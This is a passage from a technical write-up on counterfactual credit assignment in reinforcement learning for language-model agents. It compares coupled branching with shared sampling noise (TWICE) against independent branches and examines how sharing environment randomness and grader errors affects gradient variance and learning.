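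Keys based on turn numbers can still pair events that don't correspond. If the museum agent's branch repeats the museum search, it may look up Mara Lin's birthplace at turn 3, where the realised episode opened a page. Two different decisions then get the same noise, which probably weakens the coupling.

TWICE stays unbiased however weak the coupling is, because no key occurs twice within a branch. Each token gets noise that has played no part in the text so far, so each branch taken by itself is an ordinary sample from the policy. The coupling affects only the variance:

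Var(D) with shared noise = (1 − ρ) × Var(D) with independent noise

Here ρ is twice the covariance of the two outcomes, divided by the variance of D under independent noise. If the two outcomes have equal variances, ρ is their ordinary correlation. Surio and colleagues measured an average ρ of 0.57, which leaves 43% of the independent-noise variance. For a step that passes 55% of the time and an alternative that passes 45%, this correlation would reduce the number of pairs needed from 198 to about 85.

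Surio and colleagues write that TWICE never does worse than independent branches on the same budget, apart from the sampler's small overhead. This holds only on average over the steps the policy might take, as does the guarantee in *Cord*, so sharing noise can still make results worse at a particular step.

### What coupling adds to the scores

The main experiments trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on two sets of questions, with at most four searches per question. These are the average percentages of exactly correct answers on seven question sets, with the number of tokens generated relative to GRPO:

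| Method | 3B model | 7B model | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.4 | 42.0 | 1.0× |
| GRPO with twice as many episodes | 38.1 | 42.7 | 2.0× |
| Independent branches (Counterfactual Rollout Replay) | 40.3 | 44.3 | 1.7× |
| VinePPO, two continuations per boundary | 40.8 | 44.8 | 3.2× |
| AT²PO, a tree method | 41.0 | 44.8 | 1.0× |
| TWICE | 42.7 | 46.5 | 1.7× |

On the 3B model, TWICE beats GRPO by 5.3 points. It also beats GRPO with twice as many episodes by 4.6 points, while generating fewer tokens. The gain over GRPO is larger on questions that need several searches (7.1 points) than on simpler ones (2.9 points), as one would expect from better step credit.

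Only part of this gain comes from sharing noise. The tree method already gains 3.6 points over GRPO without generating any extra tokens. When Surio and colleagues limited the extra tokens to 20%, TWICE scored 40.9, about the same as the tree method.

The 2.4-point gap between TWICE and independent branches also overstates the benefit of coupling. Surio and colleagues say the two differ only in coupling and in how they spend the budget, but their version of Counterfactual Rollout Replay replaces GRPO's score at the branched turns. TWICE adds to that score and loses a full point without it.

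A cleaner comparison keeps everything in TWICE the same except the noise:

| Noise for each token depends on | Correlation ρ | Credit with the wrong sign | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing shared between the branches | 0.02 | 20.4% | 41.2 |
| Episode, number of tokens so far | 0.29 | 14.8% | 41.6 |
| Episode, turn, position in the turn | 0.49 | 8.6% | 42.3 |
| Episode, turn, line, position in the line (TWICE) | 0.57 | 6.9% | 42.7 |
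| Episode, last four tokens | 0.61 | 6.1% | 42.4 |

Coupling therefore gains about 1.5 points. Using a single seed per episode (second row) keeps about half of the correlation, presumably because some alternatives have the same length as the original. Restarting the noise at each turn recovers most of the rest.

An agent's turns normally reach the server as separate requests, so giving each turn its own seed could provide much of this benefit if the server reseeds its random number generator for each request. The seeds have to differ between turns, because otherwise every turn in an episode starts with the same noise and the text is no longer a proper sample from the policy.

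The last row, which uses the last four tokens as the key, has a similar defect. It realigns the branches quickly because any shared phrase is enough, but if the agent writes the same four tokens twice, it gets the same noise both times and is too likely to continue the same way. In a small artificial search task, Surio and colleagues used only the previous token as the key. Keys repeated in 21% of first queries, which moved 11% of the probability to the wrong queries. They conclude that exact sampling matters more than tighter coupling. They may be right, but the difference in score is only 0.3 points, and TWICE's own score has a standard deviation of 0.29 across three training runs.

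In another test, adding shared noise to Tree-GRPO, an existing tree method, raised its score from 40.5 to 41.8 with no extra tokens. This 1.3-point gain is close to the 1.5-point gain in the cleaner comparison.

### Fewer wrong signs and more ties

Surio and colleagues compared each method's credit with a more accurate estimate of the advantage at 1,036 decisions. Among the 612 decisions with an estimated advantage of at least 0.05 in either direction, GRPO's credit had the wrong sign for 31.8%, Counterfactual Rollout Replay's for 21.7% and TWICE's for 6.9%.

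This measure favours methods that often return zero, because a zero never has the wrong sign. A method that gave every step zero credit would score a perfect 0%. TWICE returns zero often. In the pairs used for training, its two outcomes were equal 71% of the time, against 48% for independent branches:

| Training pairs | Tie | Right sign | Wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent branches | 48% | 30% | 22% |
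| TWICE | 71% | 22% | 7% |

TWICE gives credit less often, but about three out of four of its non-zero credits have the right sign, compared with fewer than three out of five for independent branches. This is an improvement because a tie contributes nothing to the update, while a wrong sign pushes the policy in the wrong direction. The advantage would nearly disappear if we had to guess the better step from a single pair and flipped a coin for ties. In the artificial search task, where exact values are known, shared noise gave the right sign 56% of the time with one pair and independent noise 57%. With 4 pairs the figures were 70% and 65%, and with 16 pairs 89% and 76%.

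The table also shows that TWICE has 15 percentage points more right signs than wrong ones, compared with 8 for independent branches. Coupling can't explain this gap, because it doesn't change the average difference, and the two margins would be the same if both methods had branched from the same steps. TWICE must have branched from steps with larger effects, either because of its budget rule or because the two trained policies differed.

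The reference estimates are also less accurate than they might appear. Each one uses 128 rollouts, which would give a standard error of at most 0.044 if they all went into a single success rate. But an advantage is the difference between two success rates, with 64 rollouts for each, and its standard error can be as high as

√(0.25/64 + 0.25/64) ≈ 0.088

This is larger than the cutoff of 0.05. At success rates near 50%, a step with no effect would pass the cutoff 57% of the time, with a random sign. For a step with a true advantage of +0.1, the reference itself would pass the cutoff with the wrong sign about 4–5% of the time. So the exact figure of 6.9% doesn't mean much. The gap between 6.9% and 20.4% in the cleaner comparison is too large to be due to chance errors in the reference estimates, though the high number of ties explains part of it.

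TWICE also scores higher on a measure that doesn't reward ties in this way. The correlation between its credit and the reference advantage was 0.72, compared with 0.51 for VinePPO.

### When does the faster rate apply?

The boldest theoretical claim by Surio and colleagues is that, with shared noise, the number of pairs needed to find the sign of an advantage Δ grows as 1/Δ instead of 1/Δ², which matches the rate seen earlier with the best possible coupling.

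The proof of the faster rate requires that the better step lose at most a fraction Δ of the pairs, where Δ is its advantage. For a two-point advantage, the limit is 2% of the pairs. Under this condition, 6 log(1/δ)/Δ pairs are enough to get the sign of the advantage right with probability 1 − δ.

The theorem gives a loose upper limit on the number of pairs needed. For a ten-point advantage and 95% accuracy, the limit is 180 pairs, but about 140 independent pairs would be enough. The theorem is mainly useful for showing how the required number grows as effects shrink.

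On average, the condition holds in the training data, where reversals occur in 7% of pairs and the average margin is 15 points. But the average includes many large effects, and the faster rate matters for small ones. Surio and colleagues report a correlation of 0.72 for steps with a reference advantage below 0.05. If both branches pass about half the time, a correlation of 0.72 leaves D with a variance of 0.14, and the share of reversals follows from that:

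| Advantage | Pairs the better step loses | Condition holds? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.6% | Barely |
| 0.02 | 6.0% | No |

At an advantage of 0.02, the gap would equal two standard errors after about 1,400 pairs with shared draws, compared with 5,000 independent pairs. This large saving is what a correlation of 0.72 ordinarily gives. The faster rate requires the correlation to keep rising towards 1 as the advantage shrinks.

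Surio and colleagues argue that it will, because a decision that barely changes the rest of the episode leaves both branches with the same text. This is true of decisions with little effect on the text, but a decision can change the text a lot while barely changing the chance of success. For example, two good search queries may find different pages that are equally useful. The same noise can then affect the two branches differently, so reversals can remain common even if the advantage is zero. The faster rate therefore applies to steps that change the text little, not to all steps with small advantages.

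### Which steps can use the paired outcome?

Sharing noise also limits which steps can receive the difference D as credit, because the branch's outcome R′, like any baseline, must not depend on the step it is compared with.

TWICE meets this condition at the branched turn. Given the prefix, the original turn depends only on its own noise, the alternative depends on fresh noise, and everything later depends on later noise. R′ is therefore independent of the agent's original step, given the prefix. This independence holds for all the tokens of the branched turn, so they can share its credit.

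At the next turn the condition fails, because the noise that selects the agent's next step in the realised episode also selects the next step in the branch. Suppose that after the branched query, the agent opens page A or page B with equal probability, and the shared noise makes it open the same page in both branches. The realised query has found background that makes the choice less important, but in the branch everything depends on it:

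| Page opened | Pass rate, realised episode | Pass rate, branch | Average D | True advantage of the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1.0 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.0 | +0.4 | −0.1 |

D is correct on average as credit for the query, because both queries lead to a pass half the time and D averages zero. But it has the wrong sign as credit for the choice of page, so it would train the agent to open the worse page.

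An independent branch avoids this problem because it passes half the time whichever page the agent opens in the realised episode. Its outcome is therefore a valid baseline for the branched step and every later one. Neither kind of branch gives a valid baseline for *earlier* steps, because both continuations share those steps and their effects cancel when one outcome is subtracted from the other.

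TWICE avoids the bias by using each branch for only one turn. A method that trains on all the branches of a tree can have this bias. For example, the coupled version of Tree-GRPO would have it if it used the difference between siblings to credit turns after the branch point.

*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) gives the general rule that a baseline can use information learned after an action, as long as the action didn't affect that information. In the paper's example, Alice plays badly in a football match but wins because her new teammate, Megan, is excellent. Ordinary training would reward all of Alice's mistakes. A baseline that accounts for Megan's skill can remove this undeserved credit. Alice learns how good Megan is only during the match, but the baseline can still use that information because nothing Alice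 did made Megan a better player.

Mesnard and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that a baseline may use information Φ from later in the episode if, given the prefix, Φ is independent of the step taken. The gradient is then unbiased, and the average squared credit is no larger than with the usual baseline V. They propose training a model to extract such information from the episode. TWICE instead runs a second episode with the same random draws, which requires an environment that can be replayed.

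Theorem 1 in the same paper covers information that does depend on the step. The baseline must then be multiplied by

π(a | h) / P(a | h, Φ)

which is the probability of the step before knowing Φ, divided by its probability afterwards. In principle, this would let the later turns use a coupled branch too. In practice, one would have to know how likely each turn was given the branch's outcome. Using the noise itself as Φ doesn't work either. The noise determines the turn completely, so every other possible turn has a probability of zero afterwards, and the theorem excludes this case.

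*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) applies the same condition to teams of agents. Each agent's baseline is the team's outcome without that agent, and the proof requires this outcome to be independent of the agent's own sampled actions.

### How coupling fades in longer episodes

Surio and colleagues also prove a lower limit on how often two branches stay identical. Suppose that, as long as the texts agree, the model's next-token probabilities in the two branches never differ by more than ε. (More precisely, ε is the largest share of probability that would have to move from some tokens to others to make the two distributions equal.) With shared Gumbel noise, the branches produce the same L tokens with a probability of at least

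((1 − ε) / (1 + ε))ᴸ

For ε = 0.001, the guarantee from shared noise is 0.998 for one token but only 0.14 for 1,000 tokens. Even a perfect coupling of each token would guarantee only 0.37 for 1,000 tokens. For 5,000 tokens, the guarantee from shared noise is below one in ten thousand.

The trained 3B search agent writes about 428 tokens per episode, and the guarantee at that length is 0.42. Episodes in the software-engineering setup in Zhang's survey averaged about 131,000 tokens. At that length, the guarantee is useless unless the two branches have nearly identical probabilities throughout.

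The coupling may still be useful, because the formula uses the largest difference at every position, when in practice most positions may have almost no difference. Two branches can also pass or fail together without having the same text. And the formula stops at the first different token, while TWICE's keys line the noise up again at the next line or turn. How much this helps depends on how similar the contexts still are, because the same noise won't select the same tokens if the agent is now reading about a different person.

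The measurements so far cover only a narrow range of episode lengths. Raising the limit from four searches to eight lowered the correlation from 0.57 to 0.50, but TWICE's lead over independent branches on multi-step questions grew slightly, from 3.0 to 3.4 points. The agent averaged only 2.6 searches per multi-step question under the lower limit, so the higher limit probably didn't come close to doubling the length of most episodes.

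Other sources of variation also weaken the coupling. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.2 lowered the correlation from 0.63 to 0.49. Replacing 30% of the retrieved passages at random, separately in each branch, lowered it to 0.36 and reduced TWICE's lead over independent branches from 2.4 points to 1.7. Independent tool noise has a much larger effect in some environments. In *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026), the variance of the credit was 934 times larger when the fire's random draws were independent in each branch than when the branches shared them.

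Training, by contrast, raised the correlation from 0.48 to 0.61 as the policy became more certain of its choices. These figures exclude alternatives identical to the original step.

TWICE led the best tree method by 2.2 points with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but by only 1.4 points with a 14-billion-parameter model, the largest tested. Besides question answering, Surio and colleagues tested two simulated text environments, for household tasks and online shopping, where TWICE again beat independent branches. They allowed at most eight searches, and they note that they did not test research agents that make dozens of tool calls.

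## Does sharing the environment's randomness improve the gradient and the learning?

In TWICE's main experiments, the search tool and the grader always gave the same response to the same input, so there was no environment noise to share. Sakib tested an environment with noise, a simulated back office where an agent handles customer requests. All eight episodes in a GRPO group got the same *schedule*, meaning the same random draws for tool faults and grader errors, but each episode sampled its own tokens. Event keys matched the draws across episodes, so a request to the same tool about the same order got the same draw in all eight. In the control condition, each episode had its own schedule.

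These episodes share only a prompt and can differ from the first token. But Sakib's formulas hold for any group of continuations from one starting point, so they also apply to siblings that branch in the middle of an episode, as long as training counts only the text after the branch point. The measured numbers may not carry over, because siblings that branch mid-episode all inherit the faults that happened before the branch point.

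### How much of the outcome is luck?

The variance of the outcome has two parts:

Var(R) = σ²_env + σ²_pol

The first part, σ²_env, is the variance of the agent's pass rate across schedules. The second, σ²_pol, is the variance within a schedule, averaged over schedules. Sakib calls the environment's share of the total, λ = σ²_env / Var(R), the *luck share*.

Suppose half of all schedules are mild and half contain bad faults, and the agent passes 80% of the time under the mild ones and 20% of the time under the others. These are also the success rates of the museum agent's two queries, so the variance splits the same way. The schedule accounts for 0.09 of the total variance of 0.25, so the luck share is 0.36.

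When two episodes have separate schedules, the difference between their outcomes has variance 2 × 0.25 = 0.50. If they share a schedule, the 0.09 due to the schedule cancels and the variance is 2 × 0.16 = 0.32. In general, sharing multiplies the variance of a comparison by 1 − λ. The remaining variance doesn't come only from skill, because the same fault can ruin one episode and leave another unharmed, depending on what the agent does next.

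Sakib measured λ by running the agent eight times under each of eight schedules on sixteen tasks. With tool faults, λ was 0.33–0.38 before training and 0.44–0.53 after. These values depend partly on how Sakib designed the simulator. In the first version, λ was only 0.03, and Sakib then rebuilt the fault system, adding outages that last for the rest of the episode. Other environments could have much more or much less luck.

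Admoni, Ziser and colleagues (2026), in *Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents*, ran seven continuations from the same mid-episode state of a survival game, using an agent that was no longer training. The best continuation beat the average by 0.455 points when each had its own environment draws, but by only 0.142 when all seven shared them, so about 69% of the spread between branches came from the game's randomness. Keeping the best branch and playing on from its end raised the final score from 32.1 without branching to 36.0 with separate draws. With shared draws the score was 31.5, no better than without branching, so most of the apparent improvement came from choosing branches with lucky draws. The comparison is rough because each condition had 30 episodes.

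### Why every token can use the comparison

With TWICE, only the branched turn can receive the difference as credit, because the shared policy noise also selects the later turns. Sharing only the environment's draws avoids this restriction, because a sibling's outcome then depends on those draws and on the sibling's own token draws, and neither depends on which token the agent chooses next in the credited episode.

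Fixing the schedule also doesn't change the policy's token probabilities. So for every token, including those the agent writes after seeing some of the faults, the siblings' mean outcome is a valid baseline and the leave-one-out gradient is unbiased. When branches start from a restored prefix, all the text after the branch point can therefore share the credit.

The idea is older than language agents. Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments*, considered a program that sends incoming jobs to one of two servers. A good decision can look bad if a burst of large jobs follows it. They proved that the baseline may use the whole future sequence of jobs, which is an early case of the rule from Mesnard and colleagues. They learned such a baseline by replaying each sequence several times.

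Dividing by the group's standard deviation breaks the guarantee, as it does in ordinary GRPO. Sharing a schedule changes how much rewards vary within a group, so the two designs can have different average updates when training includes this division, as Sakib's training runs did.

### A better comparison with a noisier gradient

Sharing a schedule reduces the variance of a comparison whenever λ is above zero, but it can still *increase* the variance of the gradient. Sakib shows this with an agent that picks 0 or 1 with equal probability. The true reward equals the pick, and the grader wrongly marks 10% of successes as failures. Each group has eight attempts, and the policy has a single parameter.

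An attempt passes 45% of the time, so its variance is 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475, and the difference between two attempts with separate grader errors has variance 0.495. If all eight attempts share one grader draw, the grader is right about the whole group 90% of the time, and each attempt then has variance 0.25. The other 10% of the time, every reward is zero. The variance of the difference is therefore 2 × 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.450, which is 9% lower than with separate errors.

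When four of the eight attempts in a group pick 1 and the grader makes no errors, the update is 0.25 toward picking 1. If the grader marks one of the four successes as a failure, the update drops to 0.1875. If a shared error makes it mark all four as failures, the update is zero. The average update for this group is 0.225 under both designs, but the standard deviation is 0.0375 with separate errors and 0.075 with a shared one.

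Sharing the environment's randomness raises the variance of the gradient over all possible groups from 0.0026 to 0.0058. The attempts all push the one parameter in the same direction, so independent errors partly average out, while a shared error removes the whole update. A group's gradient is a sum of terms that each contain a difference, and shared randomness cancels within a difference but accumulates across the sum.

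This problem arises because the update combines several episodes, so it occurs when training uses several siblings. If training instead uses one pair of branches and applies the difference D only to the step in the realised episode, the update is D ∇ log π(a | h). For a given prefix and step, its variance is Var(D) times the squared length of ∇ log π(a | h), so a less noisy comparison gives a less noisy gradient.

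Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCC*, found the same distinction in small poker games, where they branched into every legal action from one deal. With two actions, the coupling that gave the least noisy comparison also gave the least noisy gradient. With three actions, sharing all the card draws gave the lower variance for comparisons (18.2 against 25.3), but sharing only the cards dealt after the branch gave the lower gradient noise (0.078 against 0.092).

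Even a single pair can have a negative covariance, as with the two classes of customer in a queue. In *Using Common Random Numbers for Simulation-based Planning with Rollouts*, Yadav, Maliakkal and colleagues (2026) prove that sharing random numbers is never worse than drawing them independently if sharing begins only once both branches follow the same policy. For a branched step, this would mean drawing the tool's immediate response separately for each branch and sharing the randomness after that. But their proof treats draws in different states as independent, and two agents with different transcripts are rarely in the same state. In their practical tasks, full sharing always beat independent draws.

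### The exact condition for grader errors

For a grader that sometimes fails correct work but never passes incorrect work, Sakib derives exactly when sharing the error helps. Let Sᵢ be the gradient of the log-probability of episode i (its *score*), S̄ the group's average score, and rᵢ the true outcome. Without grader errors, the group's update is

g = (1/G) Σᵢ rᵢ (Sᵢ − S̄)

so each truly successful episode contributes one arrow, Sᵢ − S̄. Sharing the error lowers the total variance of the gradient if and only if

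E‖g‖² < (1/G²) E[ Σᵢ rᵢ ‖Sᵢ − S̄‖² ]

The left side is the squared length of the combined arrow, and the right side is the sum of the squared lengths of the separate arrows. The left side is smaller when the separate arrows partly oppose each other. In that case, separate errors, which each delete one arrow at random, disturb the update more than a shared error that occasionally deletes all of them. In the example with one parameter, the arrows never oppose each other, so the left side (0.050) is larger than the right side (0.014) and sharing hurts.

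The case for sharing is clearest when all eight episodes in a group truly succeed. They all deserve the same reward, so the correct update is zero. But if the grader errs separately on each episode 10% of the time, it wrongly fails at least one episode, but not all of them, in 57% of such groups. When it fails one, GRPO gives that episode an advantage of −2.47 and the others +0.35. In training, the grader scored episodes differently in 55.8% of these groups when errors were separate, and in none when errors were shared.

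A language model is also less likely than the one-parameter agent to have score vectors that all point the same way. Two successful episodes contain different text, so they may change mostly different parameters. If their score vectors are perpendicular and equally long, sharing helps when at least two of the eight episodes truly succeed and otherwise makes no difference. Sakib computed both sides of the condition at eight checkpoints of a 2-billion-parameter model, and the left side was 19–27% of the right.

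The derivation assumes that one draw can spoil every success in a group. A real grader's mistakes may depend on what the agent wrote. If they do, a shared seed wouldn't produce the same mistake in all eight episodes.

### What happened in training

Environment noise is a problem for training. When *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) injected tool failures at a rate of 10%, a 3-billion-parameter agent learned more slowly and its training became more erratic. Sakib's experiment tests whether sharing the noise offsets some of this harm.

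Sakib trained Qwen3.5-2B for 100 updates, using 24 prompts per update and eight episodes per prompt. In the tool-fault runs, every eligible call had a 25% chance of a fault, such as a failed request, a rate limit or an out-of-date record. In the grader-error runs, the tools worked, but the grader marked 10% of correct results as wrong. Sakib ran each design with three seeds, and both designs had the same tasks in the same order for a given seed.

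Sakib registered the analysis in September 2026, after a pilot run with shared tool faults but before all the other runs. The pilot counts as one of the three seeds. The main measure was the average success rate over training (the area under the learning curve). To meet the registered criterion, sharing had to raise it by at least 0.03 on average and improve it on every seed.

| | Tool faults | Grader errors |
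|---|---|---|
| Reduction in gradient variance | 40–63% | 21–30% |
| Gain in area under the curve, by seed | +0.054, −0.002, +0.059 | +0.001, +0.020, −0.013 |
| Average gain (95% interval) | +0.037 (−0.004 to +0.078) | +0.003 (−0.029 to +0.033) |
| Final success, shared against separate | 66.8% against 61.8% | 89.4% against 88.0% |

Neither condition met the criterion. Under tool faults, the average gain was large enough, but the gain was slightly negative on one seed. Final success under faults was higher with sharing on all three seeds, by 4.0, 1.0 and 10.2 points. This is encouraging, but if the designs were equally good, sharing would still do better on all three seeds one time in eight.

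The result for grader errors is weak evidence either way, because the errors barely hurt performance. Agents trained without any noise reached 89.9%, so there were only about two points to recover. Repeating one of the runs on different hardware changed its area under the curve by 0.05, much more than the average gain of 0.003.

Sakib measured the gradient variance separately by freezing the agent at eight checkpoints and regrouping episodes from the same pool with and without shared randomness. Sharing lowered the variance at all eight checkpoints, for both tool faults and grader errors. The checkpoints all came from two runs with shared tool faults, so the grader-error results don't cover agents trained with grader errors.

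Those figures are also for a simplified gradient. With a version closer to the one used in training, which includes division by the standard deviation and corrections for sampling, sharing still reduced the variance in 15 of 16 cases. But the reductions were less consistent under tool faults, and at the last checkpoint of the longer series the variance fell by only 10%.

### Groups with nothing to compare

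Under tool faults, all eight rewards were identical in 52–54% of the groups with a shared schedule, compared with about 13% of those with separate schedules. Such groups contribute nothing to the update. By Sakib's counts, about 31% of the groups with shared faults passed every time and 22% failed every time, compared with 9% and 4% of the groups with separate faults.

Losing some of these contrasts does no harm. If an outage makes a task impossible, all eight episodes fail whatever the agent does, and a zero update is correct. With separate schedules, some of the eight would avoid the outage and pass, and GRPO would reinforce their actions even though they passed by luck. We can't tell from Sakib's counts how many of the missing contrasts would have reflected only this kind of luck and how many would have taught the agent something.

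Either way, the group has used eight episodes. With shared schedules, a trainer that replaced every uniform group would have to generate about 2.1 groups for each useful one, compared with 1.15 with separate schedules. Branches have the same problem. In the experiment by Admoni and colleagues, all seven branches scored the same at 58.5% of decisions when the game's draws were separate, and at 84.8% when they were shared.

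Sharing also reduces the number of schedules in each update from 192 to 24, which might leave the agent less prepared for unusual faults. This problem did not appear on two fault types excluded from training, where agents trained with sharing scored 79.5% and the others 77.2%. Sharing may even help, because when all eight episodes meet the same recoverable fault, differences in their rewards reflect how the agent dealt with it. On a test where the first attempt at every change to the database failed, sharing was ahead by 5.4 points during training, but the 95% interval ran from −1.0 to +12.2.

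Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, use a coarser method that keeps more variety. They run up to half of a task's 64 episodes with tool or user noise and score the noisy and clean episodes in separate groups. This removes the luck of getting a noisy or clean episode, but not the differences among noisy episodes. Their agents did better than agents trained without noise, though no experiment isolates the effect of the separate groups.

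### Does lower variance mean faster learning?

Matching a gradient that has 40–63% less variance would take 1.7 to 2.7 times as many groups with separate schedules. Sharing did not speed up learning by anything close to that factor. The seed that supplied most of the checkpoints had consistently lower gradient variance, but it was also the one whose learning curve was slightly worse than its control's.

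One possible reason is that the variance calculation compares gradients at a fixed policy, while training also involves an optimiser that rescales each update. Both designs used the same learning rate, so neither could use a less noisy gradient to take larger steps. The variance comparison also assumes that sharing leaves the average gradient unchanged. It should in theory, but in the tool-fault samples the average was 26–49% shorter with sharing. These averages are noisy and Sakib gives no uncertainty for them, so it's unclear how much the signal-to-noise ratio improved.

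Results elsewhere are just as mixed. Hu and colleagues cut the variance of their poker comparisons by 56% by sharing draws, but in one training test the agents trained with separate draws were harder to beat on all three seeds. In another test, with five seeds, sharing draws halved the variance of the updates and produced stronger agents.

In Mao and colleagues' server program, where outside randomness dominates, accounting for the job sequence reduced the gradient variance by a factor of 50 and improved the final reward by 33%. In their other tasks, which included video streaming and simulated robots in random wind, the improvement ranged from 25% to a factor of three.

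*Branching Policy Optimization* offers a closer comparison for language agents, although it varies the number of siblings at each branch point instead of sharing environment draws. On a simulated shopping task with a fixed compute budget, it measured how much the length of the gradient fluctuated, relative to GRPO:

| Siblings per branch point | Variance relative to GRPO | Success |
|---|---|---|
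| 1 | 1.02 | 62.4% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 64.8% |
| 4 | 0.47 | 67.8% |
| 8 | 0.43 | 67.9% |
| 16 | 0.55 | 66.5% |

As the number of siblings increased to four, variance fell and success rose. Going from four to eight lowered variance a little further but left success essentially unchanged. With a fixed budget, more siblings also mean fewer branch points, so the agent gets more precise credit at fewer decisions.

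## When do coupled comparisons mislead?

Some coupling problems raise the variance of the comparison, such as when the two outcomes are negatively correlated or events receive the wrong noise. A developer can notice these by checking how much the differences vary. Other problems leave the variance low, so the results look more reliable than they are.

### One pair can't explain one episode

Suppose the museum agent passes, and a branch with a different query but the same later draws fails. This may not mean that the original query saved the episode, though Surio and colleagues come close to saying it does. They argue that the question of what would have happened to this episode has an "exact" answer because the search tool is deterministic.

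The answer is exact only for one particular way of turning random numbers into text. Take the earlier example in which the step taken passes 55% of the time and the alternative 45%. The branches disagree in 10% of pairs under the best coupling and in 50.5% of pairs with independent draws. Both designs give an average difference of 0.1, but they give very different answers about individual episodes. Among the episodes that passed, this is how often the alternative would have failed:

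| Coupling | Alternative would have failed |
|---|---|
| Best possible | 18% |
| Independent | 55% |
| Worst possible | 100% |

So the query was necessary in somewhere between 18% and 100% of the passing episodes. Measuring the two success rates more precisely won't narrow this range, because all three couplings have the same success rates.

Statisticians say that such a quantity is *not identifiable*. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, give an example with four possible outcomes:

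| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability after the original action | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Probability after the alternative | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Inversion lays the outcomes end to end from 0 to 1 and uses a random number u to pick one. If the original action led to outcome 2, then u was between 0.25 and 0.50, whether the outcomes are ordered 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 2, 4, 3. With the same u, the alternative action leads to outcome 3 under the first order and outcome 4 under the second. Both orders give the right probabilities for both actions, so no data can show which order is correct.

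Outcome 3 is a strange answer, because the alternative made it less likely and left the probability of outcome 2 unchanged. Oberst and Sontag rule out such answers with *counterfactual stability*, which allows the outcome to switch from i to j only if the alternative multiplied j's probability by a larger factor than i's. Gumbel noise satisfies this rule. In the example, only outcome 4 became more likely relative to outcome 2, so outcome 2 either stays or becomes 4. It stays 77% of the time under the formula that Surio and colleagues use for shared noise, whereas a fresh draw after the alternative would give outcome 2 only 25% of the time.

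*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* points out that replaying Gumbel noise always raises the probability of the token the model originally chose, which biases the method towards finding that nothing would have changed.

The choice of Gumbel noise is an assumption, though it may be a sensible one. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) justify it mainly by precedent, since researchers have long used the same model to study how people choose. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* cites later work showing that counterfactual stability can allow some of the answers it was supposed to exclude.

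TWICE also depends on how the noise is matched. Keys based on both turn and line sample correctly from the policy, as do keys based on turn alone, but the two can give the same episode different twins. So a step could receive a credit of 1 under one set of keys and 0 under the other.

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* includes an example of how little we can learn from a single pair. Llama 3 8B wrote a story about Captain Lyra, who reaches the Golden Isle but loses her crew and her family. The experimenters changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and reused the same sampling noise. The new story begins the same way, but Maeve wishes for her lost love and gets him back. If a grader rewarded happy endings, the name change would get full credit for the difference in this pair. We would need many pairs to find out whether captains called Maeve generally have happier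 endings.

Selecting episodes by their result makes the problem worse. Ravfogel and colleagues edited the language model GPT2-XL to place the Louvre in Rome. They then took 75 sentences in which the unedited model had placed it in Paris, inferred noise that could have produced each sentence, and replayed that noise through the edited model. The edited model still placed the Louvre in Paris in about 45% of the new sentences. The edit may have failed in some of these cases, but choosing only Paris sentences also selected noise that favoured "Paris". Fresh noise would probably have produced "Rome" more often. A developer who replays only failed episodes similarly selects for unlucky noise.

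Some random draws in the environment are easier to interpret than token-sampling noise, which doesn't correspond to any event in the world. If the search engine was down for five minutes, for example, it would have been down for either query.

This matters when someone uses single pairs to explain why an agent failed or to build a dataset of "decisive" steps, but not in training that treats each difference D as one noisy observation of an average. Explaining a failure or labeling a step decisive requires success rates from repeated runs with fresh draws. Oberst and Sontag use individual pairs more cautiously, to choose which patient records a doctor should review.

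### Comparing three or more steps

One way to test several alternatives with little compute is to continue each of them with the noise of the realised episode. Surio and colleagues call this a *star*. Every comparison uses the same realised outcome R, so if R was high by luck, the step taken looks better than all the alternatives at once.

If all outcomes have the same variance and every pair is equally correlated, any two differences in the star have a correlation of one half. Suppose six steps are equally good and their scores are fine-grained enough never to tie. The step taken then beats all five alternatives one time in six, but it would win five independent comparisons only one time in 32.

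Adding alternatives to a star therefore stops helping, just as adding independent baseline runs does. Surio and colleagues show that the variance of the credit can't fall below (1 − ρ) times the variance of a single outcome. With their average ρ of 0.57 and a success rate of 0.55, this limit is 0.106. Two separate pairs reach 0.106 with three extra continuations, and more pairs go below it. In training, a star with two alternatives scored 42.4 and single pairs scored 42.7, a difference about the size of the variation between training runs.

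With three or more alternatives, coupling can change which one ranks first. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, studied this by running different models on the same Gumbel noise. Sharing noise can reduce the number of samples needed to estimate the average difference between two models with the same error. The reduction was 40% for Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on computer science questions, and up to 75% for more similar models. For very different models, the outcomes were essentially uncorrelated and sharing noise made no difference.

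Win rates behave differently. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which its answer beats the other model's answer. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with three models and two prompts, where each answer is either good or bad:

| Model | Good answers, prompt 1 | Good answers, prompt 2 | Average | Win rate, independent noise | Win rate, shared noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
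| A | 40% | 100% | 70.0% | 15.5% | 5.3% |
| B | 48% | 90% | 69.0% | 15.7% | 2.3% |
| C | 50% | 89% | 69.5% | 16.2% | 3.0% |

C ranks first and A last under independent noise, but A ranks first under shared noise. These rankings come from exact win rates, so more samples would not resolve the disagreement.

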